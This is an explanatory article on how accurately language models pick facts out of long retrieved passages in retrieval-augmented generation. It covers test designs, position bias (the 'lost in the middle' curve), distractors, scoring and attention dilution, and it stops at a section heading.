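# How reliably language models extract facts from long retrieved passages

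## What the model is asked to read, and how its reading is tested

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches text from a store of documents, and a language model then uses that text to answer a question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They distinguished facts held in the parameters a model acquires in training from facts held in an outside store, which people can inspect and revise without retraining the model. Firms now use RAG to answer questions about their own contracts, manuals and records. The method depends on the model picking the right sentence out of several thousand words of search results.

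### One question, followed through the system

Suppose a property manager wants to know how many days' notice the tenant of a warehouse on Harbour Street must give to end the lease. The manager's firm keeps thousands of leases and letters in a searchable store. The answer is in a single sentence on the sixth page of one lease: "The Tenant may end this agreement on ninety days' written notice."

The system will give the model about 4,000 tokens of text, or about 3,000 words. A token is the unit of text a model processes, about three quarters of an English word. The firm can use one continuous passage of that length, which would cover most of the lease, or twenty pieces of 200 tokens, each a paragraph or two, from anywhere in the store.

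Before anyone asks a question, software cuts every document into chunks, the pieces that it will store and search. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. The file search tool that OpenAI sells to developers cuts at 800 tokens by default and accepts any maximum from 100 to 4,096, a range that includes both of the property manager's options. Cutting can separate a sentence from the context needed to understand it. The notice clause refers to "the Tenant" and "this agreement", while the words "Harbour Street" appear on page one. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, describe a search that missed the chunk explaining why the Philippines has so many typhoons, because that chunk called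 the Philippines only "the country".

To index the chunks, an embedding model then turns each one into a long list of numbers, designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a list too. The retriever, which ranks stored text by its estimated relevance to the question, then compares the lists. Karpukhin and colleagues used the dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A high sum means a close match, even where the words differ, as in their example of a question about a "bad guy" and a passage about a "villain". Many systems also run an ordinary keyword search.

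The retriever keeps the k highest-scoring chunks. A second model, the reranker, often then reads each chunk together with the question and reorders the chunks. In *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) then add a consolidation stage that trims the results to fit the language model's limits.

Software then puts the remaining text and the question into a single prompt. A passage is any continuous piece of retrieved text in that prompt, and it can be larger than the chunk that matched. In small-to-big retrieval, which AWS offers as "hierarchical chunking", the system searches small chunks but adds the larger text around each match to the prompt. The prompt has to fit the model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once. Current models can easily fit 4,000 tokens. OpenAI's tool adds up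 to twenty chunks of 800 tokens each by default, for a maximum of 16,000 tokens.

Pasting all the retrieved passages into one long prompt puts them in an order, so something has to be in the middle. Lewis and colleagues instead had their model read each passage separately, next to the question, and combined the resulting probabilities afterwards, so no passage came before or after another.

The reader is the language model that receives all this and writes the answer. The gold passage is the one with the ninety-day clause. A distractor is a passage that is related to the question but does not answer it, such as the lease of the café next door, with sixty days' notice, or the clause in the warehouse lease about notice of a rent review. Filler is text with no bearing on the question, such as a memo about fire drills.

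### Four ways to get the answer wrong

The gold passage may never reach the reader. The retriever might rank it 35th when the system keeps only twenty passages, or a later stage might drop it. In either case, the reader isn't at fault for missing the clause, but it can still fail by making up a number.

Even when the prompt contains the gold passage, the reader can fail in three ways. It may overlook the clause and reply that the documents do not specify a notice period. It may take its answer from a distractor and say sixty days. Or it may find the right clause but reason from it incorrectly. For example, if asked when a tenant who gives notice on 3 March can leave, it might find the ninety-day notice period but answer 3 May instead of 1 June. Leung and colleagues report a similar error, in which a model placed December before October of the same year.

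Researchers classify these errors differently, which affects the counts they publish. Barnett and colleagues use one category, "Not Extracted", for every case where the answer is in the prompt but the model fails to extract it, and they say the usual cause is noise or contradiction in the text. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) classifies an error as a reasoning error whenever the system had retrieved enough evidence. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test on company filings, treats distractor errors as a kind of retrieval error, even though the gold passage was present. The café lease error would therefore count against the reader in *Doctor-RAG* and against the retriever in *Fin-RATE*.

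A wrong answer can also have more than one cause. Leung and colleagues list sixteen error types and let several apply to one answer, since an early mistake tends to produce later ones. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) instead assigns each wrong answer a single cause, using a fixed order of priority. A rough way to sort the four failures above is to check whether the gold passage was in the prompt and, if it was, to give the reader that passage alone and ask again. If the reader still fails, it cannot use the fact. If it succeeds, the surrounding text caused the error, and the original wrong answer usually indicates how. An answer of "sixty days" points to the café lease, and "not specified" points to an oversight.

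Another way to separate the failures is to make the model cite its evidence. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) numbers the lines of the input and requires the model to return both an answer and the lines that support it. In its example, the question is which character cannot eat brandade, a dish made with fish, and the evidence is a remark at line 1,284 that Stuart has been vegan for years. A model that cites line 1,284 but names someone else has found the fact and misused it. If it answers "Stuart" but cites a different line, it may have guessed, and a test that scored only the answer would mark it correct.

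### Three basic tests

To study the reader by itself, experimenters usually remove the retriever. They build the input by hand to guarantee that it contains the answer, then vary the answer's position and the amount of surrounding text.

The simplest design is the needle in a haystack. *Needle In A Haystack* (Kamradt, 2023) puts a random statement (the needle) into a long text (the haystack), asks the model for it, and repeats the test at many depths and text lengths. For example, the text might be a series of gardening essays with the sentence "The secret passphrase is K7Q2M" inserted, and the question would be what the passphrase is. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) uses this form, with old books as filler and a new random code in each trial, so the model can't have memorized the code in training. The test is still easy in another way, because nothing else in the text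 looks like a passphrase and the question repeats the needle's wording. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) makes it harder by adding needles of the same form. The text might give one magic number for "long-context" and another for "large-model", while the question asks for only one of them.

Key-value lookup tests retrieval without ordinary language. The model receives a list of paired codes, such as a41 with 9f0, c77 with 2be and e03 with 51d, and must return the code paired with c77. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used lists of 75, 140 and 300 pairs, with long random identifiers instead of these short codes. All the pairs have the same form and the codes have no meaning, so the test isolates the ability to match a string and copy what follows it.

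Question answering over several documents comes closest to the property manager's problem. Liu and colleagues took real search queries, such as who got the first Nobel prize in physics, and gave the model ten, twenty or thirty short Wikipedia passages, only one of which held the answer. They moved that passage up or down the list without changing any of the content.

Studies differ in how they choose the distractors, the passages that surround the gold one. Liu and colleagues ran a retriever and kept the passages most relevant to the query that did not contain the answer, so their distractors are the kind a live system would return. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows the same layout, with twenty documents and the gold one in five different places, but draws the other nineteen at random from the same dataset, so most of them are less relevant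 to the query. A model could do well on this test and still be misled by a relevant passage that lacks the answer.

### What the scores measure

*SQuAD* (2016) defines exact match as the percentage of answers identical to one of the accepted answers once punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" are removed. This measure is easy to compute but strict. If the answer key has "ninety days", then "90 days" fails. Liu and colleagues scored more loosely and accepted any output that contains a correct answer. Their rule would accept the wrong answer "ninety days for the landlord, sixty for the tenant" because it contains "ninety days". Li and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues as the precedent for their "exact match", so a study that uses the term may have applied either rule. Other researchers have a second language model judge whether the answer has the right meaning.

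Two further runs help interpret an accuracy figure. Closed-book accuracy, measured with no passages, shows how often the model answers correctly from memory or by luck. Oracle accuracy, measured with only the gold passage, shows how well the model does when it has nothing to search through. Suppose a model scores 70% with twenty passages. If its closed-book score is 55% and its oracle score is 90%, the passages added 15 of the 35 points they could have added. If its closed-book score is 2%, as one would expect for private leases, the same 70% comes largely from reading the passages. Neither score is a strict limit, because distractors can lower a model's accuracy below its closed-book score, and a second passage sometimes raises it above the oracle score by supplying context that the gold passage lacks.

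The retriever has its own measure. Recall at k is the share of questions for which the answer is somewhere in the top k retrieved pieces. *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021) describes retrieval as a strict upper bound on the whole system, which is nearly right. Lewis and colleagues found that their model could sometimes answer correctly when no retrieved document contained the answer. If R is recall, a the reader's accuracy when the answer is present and b its accuracy when it is absent, then

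overall accuracy = R × a + (1 − R) × b.

If retrieval succeeds on 85% of questions, and the model answers 90% of those and 20% of the rest correctly, the system gets 79.5% of all questions right. Three of those percentage points come from questions on which retrieval failed.

Recall can overstate how well a retriever works, because the usual check is whether the answer's words occur in the text. Any lease with a ninety-day clause would pass. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter standard, that the text must contain enough information to support a definite answer to the question. A 200-token chunk that says "ninety days" without identifying the lease fails that standard. Recall at k also counts passages regardless of their size. For the property manager, the fair comparison is between recall at 1 with 4,000-token passages and recall at 20 with 200-token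 passages, since both retrieve 4,000 tokens.

### What "reliably" should mean

Position spread is a reader's accuracy with the gold passage in the best position minus its accuracy with the passage in the worst. The figures below are invented accuracy percentages for two readers that answered the same questions with the gold passage in five different positions.

| Position of the gold passage | Reader A | Reader B |
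|---|---|---|
| Start | 96 | 86 |
| One quarter in | 90 | 85 |
| Middle | 69 | 84 |
| Three quarters in | 88 | 85 |
| End | 97 | 85 |
| Average | 88 | 85 |
| Position spread | 28 | 2 |

Reader A has the better average, with about one wrong answer in eight. But when the notice clause is in the middle of the prompt, nearly one answer in three is wrong, so someone who sees only the average will expect too few errors in those cases.

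Chance alone can produce a small spread between the best and worst of five position scores. If a model were 85% accurate at every position, testing it on 100 separate questions per position would produce a spread of about 8 points, and 500 questions per position would produce a spread of nearly 4. Most studies ask the same questions at every position, which reduces this spread but doesn't eliminate it.

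An average over five positions also assumes that facts turn up equally often in each, which may not be true. If the retriever is good, a ranked list of twenty passages tends to have the gold one near the top, whereas the clause could be anywhere in a single long passage from a lease. An engineer can measure these frequencies and weight the scores to match, but the property manager can't and doesn't know where the clause is. The score at the worst position is the useful one for them, because accuracy over any mixture of the tested positions cannot fall below it.

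A reader finds facts reliably, in the sense a user needs, if its accuracy at the worst position stays close to its oracle accuracy, on questions it could not have answered closed-book and among distractors like those a real retriever returns. Liu and colleagues similarly wrote that a claim of robust use requires a minimal gap between the best and worst cases. Joren and colleagues hold that a model without enough information, in the text or in its own memory, should decline to answer or ask for more. If the lease is missing from the property manager's prompt, the model should therefore reply that the documents do not say, because a guess of "sixty days" could cost a month's rent.

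## How accuracy depends on where the fact lies

### The U-shaped curve

Most tests of position follow the question-answering design that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023. They used 2,655 queries that people had typed into Google. Each distractor was at most 100 tokens long, and the most relevant ones came first. A list of twenty passages averaged about 2,950 tokens, somewhat less than the property manager's 4,000. As the gold passage moved through lists of twenty, they got these accuracy percentages:

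| Model | Closed-book | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Oracle | Position spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 | 22.0 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 | 16.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 | 4.5 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 | 4.2 |

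OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the passage containing the answer came first, 53.8% when it came tenth, and 63.2% when it came last. These scores form a U on a graph, and researchers have since called the dip "lost in the middle". With 2,655 questions, each score has a standard error of about one point, so the 22-point gap between the highest and lowest is too large to be due to chance.

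When the answer was in the tenth or fifteenth passage, GPT-3.5-Turbo did slightly worse than it did with no passages at all. With thirty passages, it scored below its no-passage accuracy at five of the seven positions tested, with a low of 50.5%. This may be partly because the prompt restricted the model to the search results, even when it could have answered correctly from memory.

Lengthening the list reduced accuracy most when the gold passage was in the middle. Liu and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16,000-token window. With the gold passage first, its accuracy was 76.9% in lists of ten, 75.7% in lists of twenty and 73.4% in lists of thirty. Its lowest score fell much faster, from 61.0% to 54.1% to 50.5%. The larger window did not itself improve accuracy, since the two versions' scores never differed by more than 0.3 points on inputs that fitted both.

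Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct have small position spreads, but a small spread is weak evidence of reliability without knowing how far a model's scores are from its oracle accuracy, measured with the gold passage alone. MPT's oracle accuracy was 81.9%, and it never scored more than 56.3% with nineteen distractors added. That is a drop of at least 25.6 points, compared with at most 4.5 from moving the gold passage. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 12.5 points to the distractors even with the gold passage in its best position, and up to 22 more when the passage moved.

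Liu and colleagues checked several other explanations for the U-shaped curve. They had sorted the distractors by relevance, so the models might have learned to trust the top of a ranked list. When they shuffled the distractors and said so in the prompt, accuracy fell slightly for facts at the start and rose slightly for facts elsewhere, but the curve was still U-shaped. It kept that shape when they used only unambiguous questions, and when they replaced the distractors with random Wikipedia passages, although every model then scored higher. GPT-4, which they tested on 500 questions, was more accurate than the other models, but its accuracy also dipped for facts in the middle.

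Liu and colleagues also ran a more realistic experiment, in which a retriever chose all the passages and the answer could be in several of them or in none. Going from twenty passages to fifty improved accuracy by only about 1.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1% for Claude-1.3, although the retriever's recall was still rising. At the average passage length in the main experiment, thirty more passages add about 4,400 tokens to every prompt. They suggested moving relevant passages closer to the start or retrieving fewer passages.

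### The same test on newer models

In October 2026, Li and colleagues repeated the twenty-passage design on eight models. The smallest was Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, and the largest included DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion, and GPT-5.2. They used 500 questions in each of four languages and put the gold passage in the same five places. These are the position spreads, in percentage points, with thinking mode off:

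| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

GPT-5.2's English spread is about a tenth of GPT-3.5-Turbo's in 2023. Larger models generally had smaller spreads, but in Arabic, Qwen3-8B had a smaller spread than DeepSeek-V4, which has 200 times as many parameters. The average spread across all eight models was 3.1 points in English and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish, so an English test can understate how much a model's accuracy varies with the fact's position in other languages.

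Many of these spreads are close to what chance would produce. At 80% accuracy, a score from 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If each position had its own questions, chance would produce a spread of about 4 points, but using the same questions at every position reduces this. If position had no systematic effect, but the result changed at random on one question in ten between any two positions, the expected spread would be about 2.3 points, slightly more than GPT-5.2's in English. Chance alone may therefore explain the English spreads of 2 to 3 points, but the 6-point spreads in Arabic are harder to explain that way.

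The shape of the curves suggests that some of the effect is real. Li and colleagues found that most models still did better with the gold passage at the beginning or end than in the middle. If the differences were only noise, the low points could fall anywhere. But all the models answered the same questions, so their similar results are weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be.

Memorization could also flatten the curves. The questions come from MLQA, a public dataset built from Wikipedia, and a model that has memorized an answer can give it wherever the gold passage is. Li and colleagues published no closed-book scores for this test, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from reading the passages. Memorization would not help a model answer questions about a firm's private leases.

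### Random passages make the test easier

Li and colleagues used random distractors, which is comparable to placing the property manager's warehouse lease among memos about fire drills and parking. The risk of error is greater when the other documents are nineteen leases with their own notice clauses.

Hutter, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, placed the gold passage, which contains the answer, at every position in lists of five and ten passages. The other passages were either random or hard distractors, which a keyword search had ranked as relevant but which lacked the answer. With random passages, position had no significant effect on the three larger models, Llama 2 7B, Solar 10.7B and Mixtral 8x7B. With hard distractors, it significantly affected all three. In lists of five, moving the gold passage from first to last lowered Llama 2's score by 12.45% among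 hard distractors and by 1.16% among random passages. Mixtral's score rose by 6.81% and 1.95%, respectively. TinyLlama, a much smaller model, depended strongly on position in both conditions.

Liu and colleagues still found a dip in accuracy with random passages. But all of these models date from 2023 or early 2024. GPT-5.2's curve was flat among random passages, which does not show how it would do among twenty similar leases.

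The closest recent evidence comes from smaller models, in *Make Position Uninformative* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Ma and colleagues used the original Google queries and distractors chosen by a retriever to test Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On 735 questions with twenty passages each, Vicuna-7B scored 58.0% with the gold passage in first or last place and 46.7% with it in tenth place. Because Liu and colleagues' scoring rule favours long outputs, Ma and colleagues had another language model judge the answers without seeing the passages or the gold passage's position.

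Ma and colleagues also showed that a short round of extra training can raise the middle. For each training question, they first recorded the model's own answer when it had only the gold passage. They then put that passage at a random place among nineteen shuffled distractors and trained the model to give the same answer. For Vicuna-7B this took 2,287 examples and 51 minutes on a single graphics processor. Its scores on the 735 questions changed as follows:

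| Position of the gold passage | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 58.0 | 55.1 |
| 5th | 49.1 | 57.0 |
| 10th | 46.7 | 61.1 |
| 15th | 48.2 | 64.5 |
| 20th | 58.0 | 65.7 |

The worst score rose by 8.4 points, but the spread between positions fell only from 11.3 to 10.6 because accuracy at the end of the list also improved. A buyer comparing spreads would miss most of the gain. Accuracy rose at every middle position in all six models that Ma and colleagues trained.

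When Ma and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B to give the correct answers, shuffling the distractors instead of leaving them in the retriever's order raised its accuracy with the gold passage first from 53.3% to 62.2%. A retriever puts the most answer-like distractors at the top, so a model trained on lists in that order learns that a promising passage near the top is often wrong. It then gives less weight to early passages even when one of them is right. A firm that trains a reader on its own search logs could create this position bias without noticing.

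In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found that position had only a marginal effect in working retrieval pipelines. In a live system, the positions that make a model more likely to use the passage containing the answer also make it more likely to be misled by a distractor, a passage that seems relevant but doesn't contain the answer.

### Thinking mode

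Li and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 in thinking mode, in which a model writes out extended reasoning before it answers. Both curves became flatter. To see why, they examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better in thinking mode than without it. In 38% of these cases, the model without thinking had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting passages. In another 28%, it had cited supporting passages but left out the most relevant one. They found no visible reason for the remaining 34%.

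Written reasoning may help by bringing the evidence together. A model in thinking mode can copy the notice clauses from three leases into its notes and compare them there, so the distance between them in the prompt matters less. The 65 cases cannot confirm this, since Li and colleagues chose them because thinking had helped. For the same reason, the cases do not show how often thinking hurt.

The benefit of thinking mode also depends on how large the spread is without it. DeepSeek-V3.2's spread in English was 2.1 points without thinking, which may have been noise. Its Arabic spread was 6.3 points, so there was more to gain. Thinking mode also makes every answer slower and more expensive, which Li and colleagues note may rule it out for real-time use.

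### The worst position is not always the middle

In Hutter and colleagues' experiments with hard distractors, Llama 2 and Solar did worse when the gold passage was near the end, while Mixtral did worse when it was near the start. On one set of questions, Llama 2 scored higher when the gold passage was in one of the three middle positions of a five-passage list than when it was first or last, which is the opposite of the usual pattern.

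Liu and colleagues had already found that the pattern can change with size within one family of models. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was more accurate only for facts near the end of the list, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions showed the U-shaped pattern, with higher accuracy at both ends. Training the 13-billion-parameter version to follow instructions reduced its spread in accuracy across positions from about 20 points to about 10. Flan-UL2, whose encoder can relate each passage to later ones as well as earlier ones, had a spread of only 1.9 points on inputs no longer than those in its training. On longer inputs, its accuracy also dipped for facts in the middle.

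Part of the difference in accuracy between positions comes from the network's design. Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026), in *Mixing Matters*, moved the gold passage through every position in ten-passage lists, using 800 of Liu and colleagues' questions. They compared a small transformer, the design behind most language models, with two state-space models of similar size, which carry earlier text forward in a running internal state. The transformer was 5.2 points more accurate with the gold passage at the start than in the middle (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 7.2). Neither state-space model had this advantage at the start. All three models were 7.5 to 10.5 points more accurate with the passage at the end than in the middle.

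These models are small and were not trained to follow instructions, so their results are weak evidence about GPT-5.2. But their confidence intervals extend about 2 points either way, even with 800 questions and the same distractors at every position. This is another reason to give little weight to 2-point differences from 500 questions.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. When Behera and colleagues changed the prompt template on 200 questions, the transformer's advantage at the start fell from 7.0 points to 0.5. *Lost in the Evidence?* (2026), an attempt to reproduce earlier findings on passage order, reports that the results changed with the sample of questions, the quality of retrieval and the model. To find out where a reader is weak, an engineer has to test it with the prompt and the kind of documents that the system will use.

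The effect of a fact's position on accuracy also changes as the input fills the context window. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) tested six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They put the relevant text at the start, middle or end of filler and asked true-or-false questions about it. They measured input length as a share of each model's window, because 8,000 tokens fill Gemma 2's window but only about 6% of Llama 3.1's.

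When the input filled up to about half of the context window, the models did worst with relevant text in the middle. With longer inputs, accuracy at the start fell until it was no better than in the middle, while accuracy at the end remained steady. When the window was nearly full, accuracy was highest at the end and lowest at the start. Veseli and colleagues argue that this reconciles earlier studies, since those that found a dip in the middle used inputs well below half the window, while some that used inputs of 100,000 tokens or more found no dip.

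If the pattern holds for other models, a prompt of 2,000 to 30,000 tokens in a 128,000-token window is in the range where accuracy is lowest for facts in the middle. But the property manager's 4,000 tokens would fill about 3% of such a window, which is below the lowest share that Veseli and colleagues tested, 6%. Their samples were also small, with 100 items in each of four datasets.

Each item in the study had two questions. The first asked about a fact stated in the text, such as whether Julie is younger than Julian. The second required an inference from that fact, such as whether Samantha, who is younger than Julie, is also younger than Julian. When a model answered the first question correctly, its accuracy on the second depended much less on the fact's position, and for some models hardly at all. When it answered the first incorrectly, its accuracy on the second dropped markedly for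 facts in the middle of the text. Most of the position effect therefore seems to come from locating the fact rather than reasoning from it.

Training on long text can reduce the dip in accuracy for facts in the middle. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked Hunyuan-A13B, an open model, during training on long documents. For inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model at first gave the correct answer a low probability when the needle was between 30% and 80% of the way through. This weakness shrank considerably with more training. Models with the same advertised context window may therefore differ in how well they retrieve facts from the middle, depending on how much long text they were trained on.

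### Where the question goes

Liu and colleagues put the question after the passages in their prompts. Most language models process text from left to right, so what they compute about a passage cannot depend on a question that comes later.

In a key-value lookup test with 300 pairs of codes, or about 15,000 tokens, the longer-window version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored only 45.6% when the requested pair was in the worst position. When Liu and colleagues gave the requested code before the list as well as after it, the model got every item right. Other models also became nearly perfect, and Claude-1.3 had been nearly perfect without the change.

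In question answering, the same repetition hardly helped. Accuracy rose slightly when the gold passage came first and fell slightly when it came elsewhere. Repetition may help more with codes because they have to match exactly, so a model that has the code in advance can recognize the right pair at once. Deciding whether a paragraph about physicists answers a question about the first Nobel prize takes more than matching a string.

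Behera and colleagues found that repeating the question can create a position bias. In a state-space model with no advantage for facts at the start, putting the question both before and after the passages created a 10.3-point advantage for those facts. Putting it only before the passages reduced the advantage for facts at the end from 7.0 points to 1.0. These results come from small models and 200 questions or fewer, so they are a reason to test a prompt layout before adopting it, but they are too limited to show which layout to use.

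Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, moved the whole task. They took school maths problems, each complete with its own facts and question, and put one either at the end of a long prompt or in the middle. The rest of the prompt was one of three kinds of filler: other maths problems with worked solutions, other maths problems without solutions, or ordinary prose from Wikipedia and the news. They tested nine models at about 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, moving the problem from the end to the middle changed accuracy by this many percentage points:

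| Model | Solved problems | Unsolved problems | Ordinary prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −84 | −90 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −24 | −20 | 0 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −16 | −44 | not tested |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −20 | −30 | −2 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −40 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | −14 | +2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −2 | −16 | not tested |
| Kimi k2.5 | 0 | −42 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −2 | −38 | not tested |

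When the filler was solved problems, the drop in accuracy ranged from zero to 94 points, the largest being for Qwen 2.5-7B at 64,000 tokens. MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy fell by 12 points at 8,000 tokens and 88 at 64,000. Each score comes from only 50 problems, so a score near 50% could be off by 14 points either way. After correction for the number of comparisons, 6 of the 27 differences with this filler were significant. Three were for Qwen, one at each length, and the other three were at 64,000 tokens, which is longer than most RAG prompts.

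Unsolved problems lowered every model's score. Even the four newest models (GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 and the two with "Pro" in their names) lost between 16 and 56 points across the three lengths. Thinking mode, which was on for all of them except GLM-5.1, did not prevent these losses. GLM-5.1 lost 36 to 50 points, which was within the range of the others. Longer text did not always increase the loss, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 32 points at 8,000 tokens and 18 at 64,000.

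Most of the effect disappeared when the filler was ordinary prose. Zhang and colleagues tried this filler on the five older models, and at 8,000 tokens none gained or lost more than 4 points. Only Qwen had a significant loss at greater lengths, about 30 points at both 32,000 and 64,000 tokens over two runs. GLM-4.7-FlashX lost 14 points at 64,000 tokens, which could be chance.

The wrong answers help explain the pattern, since many were correct answers to other problems in the prompt. In the five older models, when the target problem was in the middle, 76% of the errors matched the correct answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end. In short prompts with solved problems, Qwen's wrong answers all matched the answer to the last problem in the prompt, so it had apparently answered the wrong question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, with unsolved problems, they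 may have measured interference from other questions as much as an effect of position.

Failing to pick out which of fifty maths problems to solve is different from missing a notice clause in a lease. The property manager's prompt has one question in a fixed place, and only the supporting fact moves. A model can be very bad at the first task and still be good at the second, so the 94-point loss does not contradict GPT-5.2's 2-point spread, and neither number can be used in place of the other.

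In prompts of 8,000 tokens, when Zhang and colleagues left the problem in the middle and added a copy at the end, all nine models came within 4 points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. At 64,000 tokens, Qwen and GLM-4.7-FlashX still fell 10 and 12 points short of that accuracy. Adding a second copy in the middle instead was less reliable. In the 8,000-token prompts, it raised Kimi k2.5 from 40% to 92% but left Qwen at 4%. A RAG system that puts the user's question after the retrieved text already has it in the safer position. The risk is greater when the user's question comes before retrieved text that contains other questions, such as a folder of tenants' emails.

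## Why a transformer favours some positions

Most of the language models tested so far are transformers, networks in which tokens exchange information only through attention. Attention to a fact weakens as the surrounding text grows, and it also depends on the fact's position. Only the effect of position can explain why models extract facts less reliably from the middle of a passage, but the effect of length makes the problem worse.

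### How attention works

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and revises that list in every layer. Attention heads do part of this revision. For each token, a head computes three more lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It then scores the token's query against the key of every token up to that point by taking their dot product, as a retriever does to match a question with a chunk.

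The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. Finally, the head adds up all the values, each multiplied by its share. In the notation of Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, slightly simplified, the three steps are

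score: zⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d
share: αⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zᵢ)
output: o = Σ αⱼ vⱼ

where q is the query, kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, and d is the length of the query. When the model is about to write the notice period for Harbour Street, the token "ninety" in the gold passage needs a large enough share for its value to affect the sum.

### Attention thins out in longer text

Attention shares add up to 100%, so each extra token reduces the shares of the others. Suppose one relevant token scores 6 higher than all the others, which have equal scores. Since e⁶ is about 403, that token gets as much attention as about 403 of the others combined, and its share among n tokens is about 403 / (403 + n − 1).

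| Tokens in the text | Share with a lead of 6 | Lead needed to keep 29% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29% | 6.0 |
| 4,000 | 9% | 7.4 |
| 8,000 | 5% | 8.1 |
| 30,000 | 1.3% | 9.4 |

Each doubling of the text adds 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, to the lead needed. Bansal and colleagues proved the general result that, in a single attention layer, the lead has to grow with the logarithm of the length to guarantee a fixed share of attention against the worst possible competition.

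A close competitor takes much more attention from the correct token than a filler token does. If nineteen other leases each contribute one token that scores only 1 below "ninety", those nineteen tokens draw as much attention as about 2,800 tokens that score 6 below it. They alone limit "ninety" to at most 12.5% of the attention.

This example has one head, but Vicuna-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads each, and one head that sharply matches the relevant token may be enough. Training can also teach a head to give that token a larger lead. Even a 5% share of the attention may be enough, because the values of thousands of irrelevant tokens can largely cancel out in the sum. The formula does not include the token's position, so dilution can explain why long prompts are harder but not why models use facts in the middle less reliably than facts at the ends.

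Dilution affects some trained models. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports a test in which a model's queries were multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length. At 64,000 tokens, this raised accuracy from 1% to 100% with a single needle and from 0% to 83% with several similar needles. At 16,000 tokens, the same model had scored 99% and 92% on these two tasks without the change, so there was little room for improvement at the lengths of most RAG prompts.

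Other designs limit how many tokens compete for attention. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens exactly zero attention. If k tokens are relevant, each can then keep a 1/k share however long the text is. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) considers, for searches over thousands of documents, passing only the 256 highest-scoring documents to the later layers. A firm that rents a finished model cannot make either change.

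Bansal and colleagues instead adapt a trained model to each prompt. The model reads the prompt once and stores the keys and values. A few short rounds of training on random stretches of the prompt then adjust only the weights that produce the queries. On subsets of two long-text benchmarks, this raised the average score of Qwen3-4B by 12.6 and 14.1 points. The method requires access to the model's weights and some training for every prompt, but they found that it beat thinking mode when both used the same amount of compute. They also proved that the attention a reasoning token gives to a fact limits how much of that fact the token can carry, so written reasoning helps with a buried fact only if some step gives the fact enough attention.

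### The causal mask and the residual connection

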